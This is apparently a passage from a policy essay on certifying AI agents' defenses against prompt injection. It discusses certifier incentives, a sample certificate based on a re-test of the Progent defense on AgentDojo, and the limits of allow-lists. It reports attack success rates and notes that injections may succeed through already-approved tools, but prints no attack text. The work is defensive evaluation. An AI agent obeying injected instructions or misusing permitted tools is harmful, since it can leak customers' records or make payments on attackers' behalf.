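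Accredited laboratories are used to keeping records, protecting secrets and repeating a procedure exactly. This suits FIPS 140, where the right answer is known in advance. When a test involves an adaptive attacker, the result depends on the attacker's imagination and budget, and a procedure repeated exactly soon becomes a static test. Sellers also choose and pay the laboratory. Zeltser observes that auditors compete for repeat business under a similar arrangement, which can affect how thorough they are.

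Insurance might correct some of these incentives. An insurer that has to pay when a certified agent leaks a customer's records wants to know the true failure rate. AIUC's founders make this argument for their own company, which writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies being rated paid the agencies and the ratings were often too generous. The warning is fair, although rating agencies did not have to cover the losses when they were wrong, as an insurer would.

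How much the insurance helps depends on the policy. An insurer cares about the losses it covers, up to the policy's limit, and might ignore harms that the policy excludes. A single injection that works against many customers of the same model could also produce hundreds of claims at once, which is hard to price from past losses. Outsiders may also have doubts about AIUC because of its ties to Anthropic. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that AIUC's early investors include a founder of Anthropic and that its founders came partly from that company. (Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it too has an interest in this market.) These ties don't show that AIUC would favor Anthropic's models, but it should disclose them on any certificate for an agent that uses one.

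Separating the roles would help more than searching for a certifier with no stake in the result. One body could write the requirement, a second could assign and pay the testers, and a third could hear challenges from anyone who claims to have broken a defense. Sellers would pay into a common fund but not choose who attacked their product. Large buyers could also contribute, and AIUC's submission supports pooled assurance for suppliers that many banks share. The testers could then include researchers from AI companies, as long as someone else checked their work when they tested a product from their employer or a direct rival.

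### A sample certificate

The re-test of Progent by Narisetty and colleagues already supplies most of the details an honest certificate might contain. The expiry terms are a suggestion. A real certificate would also give exact version numbers, dates and the number of attempts behind each percentage.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Defense | Progent, with the rules written by a language model |
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B, both as the agent and as the writer of the rules |
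| Tester | Researchers at LaunchSafe, which builds products on this kind of defense |
| Material | AgentDojo, eight user tasks in each of three settings |
| Attacker | Places text in what the agent reads and knows that a model writes the rules |
| Budget | One standard attack and one handmade adaptive attack, no automated search |
| Outcome, standard attack | 25.8% succeeded without Progent, 4.2% with it |
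| Outcome, adaptive attack | 2.6% succeeded with Progent |
| Utility | Tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, with about 15 times as many model calls per task |
| Exclusions | Attacks that use the model's internals, attacks that use only permitted tools, misleading summaries, all other models |
| Expiry | Any change to Progent, the model, the tools or the way it writes rules, and in any case three months after the test |

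In one of the three settings, no attack worked even without Progent, so the evidence that it improves security comes from only 16 user tasks. The adaptive attack also did slightly worse than the standard one, so a careful certifier would ask for a stronger attack before issuing a certificate.

The certificate's exclusions are also serious, because an attacker limited to permitted tools may still do harm. In a talk reported by Poireault, the OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel described injections that allow-lists made easier because the commands the agent needed were already approved. If a bank gave its agent a payment tool, this certificate would not cover payments that the rules allow.

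A one-sentence version of the certificate would read: "In simulations of 24 user tasks with one small model, one adaptive attack succeeded 2.6 percent of the time, and the agent finished about a quarter of its tasks under attack." A seller could turn the same result into "independently shown to stop 97 percent of adaptive attacks". The arithmetic would be correct, but the claim would leave out that the agent resisted 74 percent of standard attacks with no defense, that it left most of its tasks unfinished under attack, and that only one adaptive attack was tried. A certifier should therefore write the short version itself and let sellers quote it only in full.

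A stronger study would support better entries in the same form. For example, AutoDojo's automated attacks on five models would support a broader statement about Progent, but that statement would still cover only attackers with a small budget.

### Whether to certify anything yet

There is a good case for waiting to certify defenses. Without an agreed budget for attackers, two competent teams can get very different results for the same defense, so a certificate might mainly reflect which team did the testing. It might also discourage people from taking precautions, such as removing a tool the agent doesn't need. If many banks rely on the same certifier, they will all share its mistakes, which AIUC itself warns could produce "correlated false confidence". Once a requirement exists, sellers will design products to meet it, as antivirus companies did with the list of known malware.

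But companies are buying agents now, and a small business that wants an email assistant can't run hundreds of tailored attacks on each candidate. Without outside evidence, it will rely on the seller's advertising, the brand, or a general benchmark, even though general ability predicted security poorly in the Arena. Refusing to certify anything would also favor large AI companies, whose own reports get attention, over a small vendor that has no other way to show that its defense works. Imperfect certificates have helped elsewhere. FIPS 140 won't reveal every weakness in a product, but it catches modules that implement a cipher incorrectly.

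No available evidence can support a general seal such as "secure against prompt injection", so the case for waiting is strongest there and much weaker for narrower statements. Laboratories can already certify that the fixed code of an action-level defense enforces its rules and that no tool call bypasses it. For any part that depends on a model's judgment, testers can issue a dated record like the sample above, without a pass mark. Buyers could compare records made with the same attacker and budget, and a bank could set a stricter limit than a travel agency.

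A public register would make both documents more useful. It should list current, expired and withdrawn certificates, and any breaks outsiders have demonstrated since the test. Sellers shouldn't be able to keep a bad result off the register by declining the certificate, because a register of only successes would have the same problem as developers' own reports.

Testers can measure whether they are ready to set a pass mark. Several laboratories could test the same defense separately, with the same budget and full knowledge of the design. If one laboratory's attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time and another's 60 percent, certification would depend more on which laboratory ran the test than on the defense. A pass mark would start to be meaningful once the laboratories' results regularly agreed and skilled outside attackers seldom did much better.
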